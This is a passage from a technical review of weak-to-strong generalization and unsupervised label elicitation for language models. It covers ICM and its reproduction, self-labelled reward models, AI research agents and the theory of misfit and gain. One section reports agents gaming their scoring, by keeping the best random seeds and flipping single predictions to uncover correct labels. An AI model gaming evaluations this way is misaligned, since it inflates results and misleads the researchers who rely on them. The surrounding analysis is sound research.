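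The researchers also tested whether other labels of the same accuracy would work as well. They flipped clean labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model's own labels, and the model's own labels still gave better results. In the linear-probe experiments, by contrast, random flips did less harm than a supervisor's mistakes. One likely reason for the difference is that the mistakes here are the model's own, so they match what it already predicts. Another is that this test put the labels in a prompt, which held only 160 examples on Alpaca, so random errors had less chance to average out.

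### A difficult reproduction

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues re-examined the method on the same datasets, using the official code and settings that the original team confirmed. The search did not maintain its accuracy. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples, and nobody could have known when to stop without clean labels.

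Much simpler methods nearly matched the published results. A prompt containing a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between the bare model and the same model prompted with many clean labels. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one point of its accuracy with clean examples. A random label carries no information about which reply is better, so the example must have helped by showing the model what kind of task to do.

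The prompts in the original experiments also ended with a stray space, which tends to make Llama models predict a number next. Removing the space improved accuracy, so some of the original gain probably came from overcoming a poor prompt.

Shrivastava and colleagues then added two steps, feeding the model's predictions back as examples for the next round and enforcing the consistency rules. This recovered 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% of the corresponding gap with fine-tuning. It also took far less compute than ICM, which needs roughly $n^2/2$ model evaluations to label $n$ examples, or about 33,000 for 256 examples and 12.5 million for 5,000.

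The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem, because the consistency rule there used the answer key to decide which answers to a question must share a label. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question asking for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The rule forces the same label on all three, so a model that labels one as false gets the others right too. TruthfulQA would otherwise have been valuable evidence, because its questions concern things that many people get wrong.

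The near tie with clean labels also depends on the size of the training set. The original experiments used about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 on GSM8K and Alpaca, training on the datasets' labels gained roughly 10 points. Their self-labelling methods mostly gained less or nothing, and some collapsed to near chance. They did not test ICM at that size, but the pattern makes sense because training on a small set mainly brings out abilities a model already has, while training on a large one can add new ones.

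### Truth or majority opinion

The blog task gives the clearest evidence that a model can overrule human error, because the right answers came from the bloggers and not from annotators. People were right 60% of the time and the model about 80%. But the comparison with human training labels used only 48 examples in a prompt, and those labels were 53.8% accurate, barely above chance. This comparison does not show what a student would learn from thousands of such labels. Shrivastava and colleagues also got about 75% from the model with no labels, so the search added little to its advantage over people.

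Alpaca is harder to interpret, because a vote among four people reduces the effect of individual mistakes but strengthens a bias that most of them share. For example, if each person has a 70% chance of choosing a worse but longer reply on certain pairs, that reply wins the vote 78% of the time when a coin toss settles ties.

| On these pairs | Agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|
| A student that always picks the longer, worse reply | 78% |
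| Another annotator from the same population | 61% |
| A student that always picks the better reply | 22% |

A student that has fully learned the shared mistake would therefore beat a human annotator on these pairs. The actual lead on Alpaca, 2.5 points of agreement, could equally have come from avoiding careless mistakes, and we can't tell from its size which explanation is right.

Some questions may have no agreed correct answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to moral judgements, for which competing moral frameworks and widespread biases make ground truth hard to construct. High accuracy on a benchmark of moral judgements shows agreement with whoever wrote its answers.

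### The reward models and the assistants

The June 2025 version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also tried ICM on Anthropic's preference data. The researchers used ICM with Claude 3 Haiku to label 6,000 comparisons from a set of nearly 400,000. They trained a reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest of the set, and trained a final reward model on the resulting labels. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for a reward model trained on the human labels for the same data.

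The researchers then used each reward model to train an assistant from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the human-supervised one. Both were much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. The reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the replies, so the 60% reflects how that model scores them. If it overrated long replies, an assistant that wrote longer ones would have had an advantage.

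A later revision replaced this experiment with a larger one on Claude 4 Sonnet, which supports a weaker conclusion. The two assistants were level on average when scored by Claude 4 Opus's reward model. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

The revised *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also compares the reward models by training set size. Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 self-labelled pairs beat a version trained on 512 human labels by 6%, and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku did so by 15.2%. When the comparison was with 5,000 human labels, Haiku still did slightly better with its own labels, but Sonnet did worse on average. On difficult chat comparisons and one set of mathematics problems, most of the reward models were near chance, but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

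Of the two models compared, the stronger one gained more from good human labels. This is some evidence against the researchers' expectation that self-labelling will work better than human labelling once models are broadly better than people at the task, though they may still be right.

The examples in this larger experiment were too long to fit together in one prompt, so the researchers changed the search. They had the model label every example and split the data into parts. They then trained a copy of the model on all parts but one, used it to relabel the part left out, and repeated the process. Where labels contradicted each other, they kept the one with the highest model confidence and changed the others to fit it.

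EleutherAI tried a similar loop, starting from a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels. Two rounds of relabelling did not consistently improve the student. EleutherAI suggests that after many rounds, the student might converge on whatever rule is most salient to it, whether or not that rule is relevant to the task.

### A preference for poems about the sun

A model that labels its own data can't learn a preference it has no reason to hold. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* shows this with pairs of poems written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, and that poem always counted as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and Llama 70B's labels were no more accurate than guessing.

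The rule about the sun is perfectly consistent, and its labels would be easy to predict from one another once enough of them were in place, but it is hard to get that many in place. Eight random starting labels have a 1 in 256 chance of all favouring the sun and the same chance of all opposing it. The model then adds labels according to its own idea of a good poem.

So people still have to supply any preference that is particular to them, such as a company's wish for two-sentence replies. The same limit should offer some protection against bias, because a model that never sees a group of annotators' labels can't learn that group's odd habits. The model could still favor long or confident replies, because that preference may appear throughout its pretraining text.

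### Stress tests of self-labelling

Canavan and colleagues found that these methods can follow a professor's stated opinion or a statement's political leaning instead of accuracy. In place of ICM, they used a loop that feeds the model's predictions back as examples, because it needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. In one of their tests, the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit. Most methods gave labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched explicitness, but the loop's labels matched explicitness better.

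In another test, they mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how society should be run. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but even methods that separated right from wrong solutions well were about equally confident about both. Many pairs of chatbot replies differ mainly in taste, so a model labelling them could easily give a firm preference when neither reply is much better.

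In the other test, when at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method that learned from them separated safe from malicious commands with an AUC above 0.75. A method trained on clean labels for an easy task reached 0.87 with Llama 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Someone using self-labelling to find rare harmful replies could face the same problem and, as Canavan and colleagues warn, might not notice until the method had failed badly.

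They also tried combining clean labels on an easy task with unlabelled examples of the hard one, and averaging many different predictors. Both methods helped in some cases, but neither was reliable.

### Nine agents and a weak supervisor

The automated weak-to-strong study also tested self-labelling, using a simple version based on the student's unaided answers. This was one of four hand-tuned methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences, while the AI agents reached 0.97. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The student is much smaller than Llama 70B and may have had less knowledge to bring out.

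Wen and colleagues ran nine agents in parallel for five days, which cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, and the agents shared results on a forum. The training comparisons came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the tests also included two other preference benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. They differ mostly in how far they trust the weak labels.

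| Method | PGR | Treatment of the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | 0.93 | Gives little weight to labels that conflict with a direction found inside the student |
| Posterior correction | 0.78 | Corrects labels by weighing the supervisor's likely error against the student's opinion |
| Overlap selection | 0.75 | Keeps the half that best fit the student's own grouping of similar examples |
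| Two-stage training | 0.68 | Trains on the supervisor's more confident half, then on everything |
| Adaptive smoothing | 0.62 | Replaces labels with the student's predictions and softens those that were hardest to learn |

The method with a PGR of 0.93 barely needs a supervisor. It first searches inside the student for a direction that gives confident, opposite scores to the two orders of a pair, A before B and B before A. This search uses no labels, so a high score could mean either "better" or "worse". The method then picks the meaning that agrees with most of the weak labels, and the supervisor only needs to be slightly better than chance for that choice to be right.

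If the direction and the weak label agree on an example, its weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, its weight is a small fraction of the lower one. The student trains once on examples sampled according to these weights, with the supervisor's soft labels still as the targets.

The method then makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that raise a second score, which also needs no labels:

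$$\big(1-\lvert p-(1-p')\rvert\big)\,\lvert 2p-1\rvert.$$

Here $p$ is the student's probability that A is better when A comes first, and $p'$ is its probability that B is better when B comes first. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Student's behaviour | $p$ | $p'$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly consistent preference for A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Preference for whichever reply comes first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
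| Firm preference for A because it is longer | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The score penalises a preference for position, a common and purely accidental fault, but it rewards a firm preference for length, because the longer response stays longer in either order. The earlier weighting doesn't remove the length preference either if the supervisor shares it, since the student and supervisor then agree. Overlap selection has a similar weakness. It keeps labels that the student's representation can predict, and labels that follow length are easy to predict.

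### How much the 0.97 means

The agents exploited their unlimited access to scoring. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others changed one uncertain prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

Testing many methods and reporting the best one inflates its score, even when no method cheats. Suppose 100 equally good methods are each measured with an independent standard error of 1.5 accuracy points. The top scorer will appear about 3.8 points better than it is, which adds 0.19 to PGR when the gap is 20 points. Scores on the same test questions are not independent, so the real effect would probably be smaller. This effect alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but the last few hundredths of the 0.97 deserve little confidence.

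The result also doesn't test human supervision, because a small model made the errors. As in the ChatGPT experiment, part of the recovered gap may consist of biases that the original annotators shared.

Tests on other tasks are a better check on whether the methods were fitted to one dataset. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports such tests for two methods developed on chat preferences. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where the best hand-tuned method reached about half as much. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

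Wen and colleagues attribute that method's failure on code to its heavy reliance on the student's unaided predictions, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. They let the settings vary between datasets but did not allow changes to the methods.

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used posterior correction and produced no clear gain. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues, in their fuller account, call it only one of the best. The result is therefore weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97, which has apparently not had a production trial.

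## What the student filters out, and what only clean labels can show

Researchers still needed clean labels to check whether the methods that trained without them had worked. For simple student models, geometry explains both how a student can become more accurate than its labels and why those labels alone can't confirm that it has.

### Errors that the student cannot express

Suppose a supervisor gives each reply a numerical score. Three properties matter in this example: whether the reply is accurate ($u$), whether it is long ($z$) and whether it contains a list ($v$). Each is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Half of all replies have each property, independently of the other two. The true score is $2u$, but the supervisor also likes length and lists, so its labels are

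$$g = 2u + z + v.$$

The student can learn any weighted sum of accuracy and length, but it has no feature for lists. A reply's accuracy and length don't help to predict whether it contains a list, so the weighted sum that best fits the labels is

$$s = 2u + z.$$

Because the properties are independent, products such as $zv$ average to zero, and the average square of a sum is the sum of its squared coefficients. The supervisor's error is $z + v$, with an average square of 1 + 1 = 2. The student drops the preference for lists, $v$, but keeps the preference for length, so its error is $z$. The average square of that error is 1, half the supervisor's, even though the student had no information about which labels were wrong.

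We can picture each scoring rule as a point, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their scores. The rules the student can express form a flat plane. Training picks the point on the plane nearest the labels, which removes the part of the supervisor's error perpendicular to the plane and keeps the part parallel to it.

The student is more accurate than its labels here because it has no feature for lists. With one, it would fit the labels exactly and inherit the whole error, much as the linear probes did when they could use all their supervisors' features. A student is strong in this sense when its features fit the truth better than they fit the supervisor's mistakes, and having more features does not guarantee this.

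### When distance from the labels equals the gain

The average squared distance between the student and its labels is the misfit. In the example, $g - s = v$, so the misfit is 1, which is also how much the error fell. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version for squared loss:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

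Like the proof for reverse KL divergence, this one assumes that the set of possible students is convex and contains the truth. It also assumes that training finds the best fit over the whole distribution of examples. If the set is flat, like the plane above, the gain equals the misfit exactly.

This follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The truth lies in the plane and the student is the point in it directly below the labels, so the three form a triangle with its right angle at the student. The squared distance from the labels to the truth is therefore the misfit plus the student's own error, which makes the student's gain over the labels equal to the misfit. If the convex set has curved edges, the angle can exceed 90 degrees, and the gain can exceed the misfit.

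Under these assumptions, whenever the student departs from the noisy labels, it gets closer to the truth. This is attractive because anyone can measure how far it departs without having clean labels.

In simulated tasks, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain matched the misfit almost exactly, even when the student could only approximate the truth. They also trained students to predict properties of molecules, such as solubility, using eight supervisors of different sizes for each of three datasets. They suggest choosing the student with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit.

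| Dataset | Lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit | True error of that student | True error of the best student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule picked the best student on two of the three datasets. But the misfit clearly overstated the gain on ESOL and FreeSolv, because it implied a negative squared error, which is impossible. All 24 students had a higher average error than the inequality allows, so at least one of its assumptions failed. The rule also uses the supervisor's true error, which requires clean labels to measure.

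### When the student drops part of the truth

Write $f$ for the true score and $d = g - s$ for the part of the labels that the student dropped. For a student that fits a weighted sum of fixed features, Li and Cai give the exact gain as

$$\text{gain} = \operatorname{avg}(d^2) - 2\operatorname{avg}(f d).$$

The first term is the misfit. The second depends on how strongly the truth correlates with what the student filtered out. If the student can express the truth, the second term is zero, which recovers the earlier result.

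Now suppose that lists do improve replies, so the true score is $2u + v$. The supervisor's error is then $z$, with a mean square of 1, and the student's error is $z - v$, with a mean square of 2. The labels, the student and the misfit of 1 are the same as before, but the student's mean squared error is now 1 higher than the supervisor's.

Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal in simulations by swapping the two models' roles. When the model with better features supplied the labels, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The reversal also occurred without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks of 2,000 examples to 5 tasks of 250. With so little data, the two-layer supervisor learned better features than the eight-layer student.

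### Two worlds with the same data

Li and Cai use a starker example to prove that the missing term can't come from unlabelled data. The variables $u$, $z$ and $v$ are again independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, but they no longer stand for anything. The labels are $2u + z + v$ and the student learns $2u + z$, as before. The truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ in one possible world and $-\tfrac12 u - v$ in the other.

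| | Truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac12 u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels minus truth | $1.5u + z$ | $2.5u + z + 2v$ |
| Supervisor's squared error | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25 |
| Student minus truth | $1.5u + z - v$ | $2.5u + z + v$ |
| Student's squared error | 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 1 = 8.25 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Gain | −1 | +3 |

The formula matches the table. The dropped part is $v$, and the average of $fv$ is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, so the gain is 1 − 2 = −1 in the first and 1 + 2 = 3 in the second.

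Any procedure that uses only the inputs, the labels and the trained student has the same information in both worlds. It must therefore give the same answer in both, and a randomized procedure is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Adding unlabelled examples or training more students on the same labels doesn't help. Neither does using the student's confidence, which is also the same in both worlds.

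The supervisor in this example is implausibly bad, since answering 0 every time would have an error of only 1.25. But the problem doesn't require such a bad supervisor. In the example with lists, the labels are informative whether lists are a quirk or a real virtue, and the data still don't show which they are.

Adding a second supervisor doesn't resolve the problem. Li and Cai add one with labels $-2u + z - v$, which reverses the gains between the two worlds. The best student trains on a mixture of the two supervisors' labels, with a weight on the first of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other. Without clean labels, the safest choice is an equal mixture, which has an error of 2.25 in both worlds, compared with 2 for the right mixture.

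An assumption from outside the data can sometimes replace clean labels. If $A$ is the strong ceiling's squared error and $M$ the misfit, the gain must lie between

$$M - 2\sqrt{AM} \quad\text{and}\quad M + 2\sqrt{AM}.$$

In the two worlds, $A$ and $M$ are both 1, so the range runs from −1 to 3, and the two worlds are at its ends. The gain is certain to be positive only when the misfit is more than four times the ceiling's error. A large misfit is therefore good evidence of improvement if the student's features are known to capture nearly all of the truth. For an unfamiliar task, that knowledge would normally come from clean labels.

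### How many clean labels settle it

Only the average of $fd$ is missing. We can estimate it by multiplying each clean label by the part the student dropped on that example, then averaging the products. With exact clean labels, one example is enough to tell the two worlds apart, because $fv$ is always positive in the first and always negative in the second. One example is enough only because there are just two possible truths.

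The number of clean labels needed depends on how noisy they are and how large the gain is. Suppose the first world's clean labels contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimated gain is $2\sqrt{1.25/n}$. The sign of the gain is reasonably clear once the estimate is two standard errors from zero, which takes about $20/\text{gain}^2$ labels. The figures below show the number needed for different gains, with noise and other variation held fixed.

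| Size of the gain or loss | Clean labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 |

The number of clean labels needed doesn't depend on how many features the student has, because only the part of the labels that the student dropped matters. Assessing several supervisors at once can take more clean labels. In simulations, Li and Cai measured how many were needed to get the sign of every supervisor's gain right 90% of the time. When the student dropped the same thing from every supervisor's labels, about 100 to 110 were enough for 2 to 256 supervisors. When the dropped parts were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 to 749 over the same range.

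Knowing the gain isn't enough to choose a supervisor. Charikar and colleagues raise the possibility of looking for supervisors with a large misfit, but Li and Cai show that this can lead to a much worse student. Suppose the student can express the truth, and one supervisor has an error of 21, of which the student filters out 11 and keeps 10. Another has an error of 1.1, of which the student filters out 1 and keeps 0.1. The first supervisor produces a much larger gain, but its student has a hundred times the error. Choosing well depends on the errors the student keeps, and estimating those takes clean labels even when the gain is known.

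With plenty of clean labels, training on them directly may be better. In Li and Cai's analysis, weak supervision beats training on clean labels alone when the clean labels are few compared with what the student has to learn, and when some mixture of the supervisors already captures most of the truth.

A random sample of clean labels can also miss the examples that matter. If the student departs from its labels mainly on a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 clean labels has a 37% chance of including no prompts of that kind. Collecting more unlabelled prompts doesn't make up for the missing clean labels.

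### What pretraining contributes

The geometric argument assumes the student already has its features. In a language model, those features come from pretraining, and two theoretical papers from 2026 propose explanations for how pretraining lets the student correct label errors.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that must find one direction in a high-dimensional space. The true answer depends on the input only through that direction, with no linear or quadratic trend. In 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with the right one. Training from there makes almost no progress, even on clean labels, when the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions.

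Principal component analysis stands in for pretraining. It finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If that direction is close enough to the one the task needs, the student starts in a region where training reduces its error despite the weak labels' bias. The error stops falling at a level set by that bias and by the noise of training. The student beats its supervisor only if that level is below the supervisor's error.

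For the three functions that Yao and colleagues worked out, the proof guarantees success only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, depending on the function. In simulations, students that started up to about 50 degrees away could also succeed. When they kept training for 2,000 steps, students with good starting points first outperformed their supervisor, but then their error slowly rose back towards the supervisor's. This resembles the late overfitting in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

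They also tested 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different points in pretraining. The supervisors, models with about a billion parameters, labelled preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each student learned only a linear layer on top of the frozen larger model. Early versions failed to beat their supervisors, but performance improved with later versions and then levelled off, with some fluctuation.

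The student's accuracy closely followed how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from the pretrained model, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. This is partly unsurprising, because the student was itself a linear layer on the same features. The experiment still supports the idea that useful features have to exist before weak labels can bring them out. It doesn't show that a student needs pretraining to beat its supervisor, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in other theoretical models it can do so without any.

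*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies reward learning. The true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction. The student's pretraining has identified the small group of dimensions that contains a task's direction, but not the direction itself. A weak reward model specialised in that task then scores examples drawn mostly from that group, and the student uses the scores to find the direction.

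This greatly reduces the data the student needs. If there are 10,000 dimensions and the student has narrowed the task down to 100 of them, it needs on the order of $100^{3/2}$, or 1,000, examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For one of the functions the theory covers, the weak model's own training would need about 10 billion. The student also keeps what it knew about other tasks, provided enough of its neurons are devoted to them.

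However, the theorem doesn't show that the student's error in direction falls below the weak model's. It explains how a few weak labels can efficiently bring out the student's knowledge, but not how the student would correct a supervisor whose direction leaned towards length. Awano and Suzuki tested their theory only on synthetic data with two-layer networks.

### Why copying can win anyway

A student with good features may still become a human simulator, like the reporter in the vault example. To prevent this, pretraining has to make the truth a better starting hypothesis than copying the labelers, and there must be too few labels to reverse that advantage.

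A small Bayesian calculation shows how quickly they can. Suppose a student already knows the true answers and considers two explanations of its labels. One is that the labels are the truth with random slips 20% of the time. The other is that they follow the labeller's own rule, which the student can predict perfectly. If 20 of 100 labels are wrong and the labeller's rule accounts for all of them, the second explanation makes those labels more probable by a factor of

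$$\frac{1}{0.8^{80}\times 0.2^{20}} \approx 5\times10^{21}.$$

If a student began with odds of a million to one in favour of random slips, the odds would turn against that explanation after about 28 labels. Capping the labels' total weight at 20 examples would prevent this, because the odds would still be about 45 to 1 in favour of random slips. But the cap would also limit what the student could learn from correct labels, and it would protect a false belief from pretraining as well as a true one.

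Real students don't carry out this calculation, and how soon they start copying also depends on how easy the labeller's rule is to learn.

### How far this applies to language models

The exact formulas describe a frozen model with a linear layer on top, trained with squared loss. Small changes to this setup complicate them. Li and Cai give the example of a student that halves every label, as strong regularisation might. If the true value is 1, the student predicts 0.5 when the label is correct, but predicts the true value when the supervisor wrongly labels it 2. Wrong labels here produce a better student than clean ones, so the strong ceiling, which is the performance of a student trained on clean labels, isn't always an upper limit.

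Fine-tuning a whole language model also changes its features. A student that starts with no feature for lists may develop one if its labels favour lists. The student can then inherit errors that it would have filtered out with frozen features. Li and Cai's results cover fine-tuning only where a linear approximation to it holds.

The positive result has some support beyond its assumptions. Charikar and colleagues found that gain still tracked misfit when they added a nonlinear function after the linear layer, which makes the set of possible students non-convex. The trend also largely held when small language models scored essays and French reviews. However, the true functions in the simulations came from the same family as the student's, which favoured the theory. The language tests again trained only a linear layer.

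Xu and colleagues' inequality covers cross-entropy and doesn't assume that the student can represent the true function. But one factor in its error term is the student's distance from that function, which nobody can calculate without clean labels. They prove for one kind of linear regression that the error term vanishes as the student grows, but they have no such guarantee for a fine-tuned language model.

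The negative result carries over much more easily because it doesn't depend on squared loss or linearity. Whenever a student disagrees with some of its yes-or-no labels, the labels could be right every time, or the student could be. The inputs, the labels and the trained student are the same in both cases, so somebody has to check some of the disputed examples to tell these cases apart.

Overruling the human labels raises accuracy if the student is right in more than half of the disputes. If it is right in 60% of them, clean labels for about 100 randomly chosen disputes would put that share two standard errors above one half. At 55%, it would take about 400. Undisputed examples don't affect this comparison, so they don't need clean labels.

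But checking where student and supervisor disagree won't reveal the preference for longer replies in the first example, because it cancels out of $g - s$. To find it, someone needs clean labels on examples where the two agree, and must think to compare long replies with short ones.
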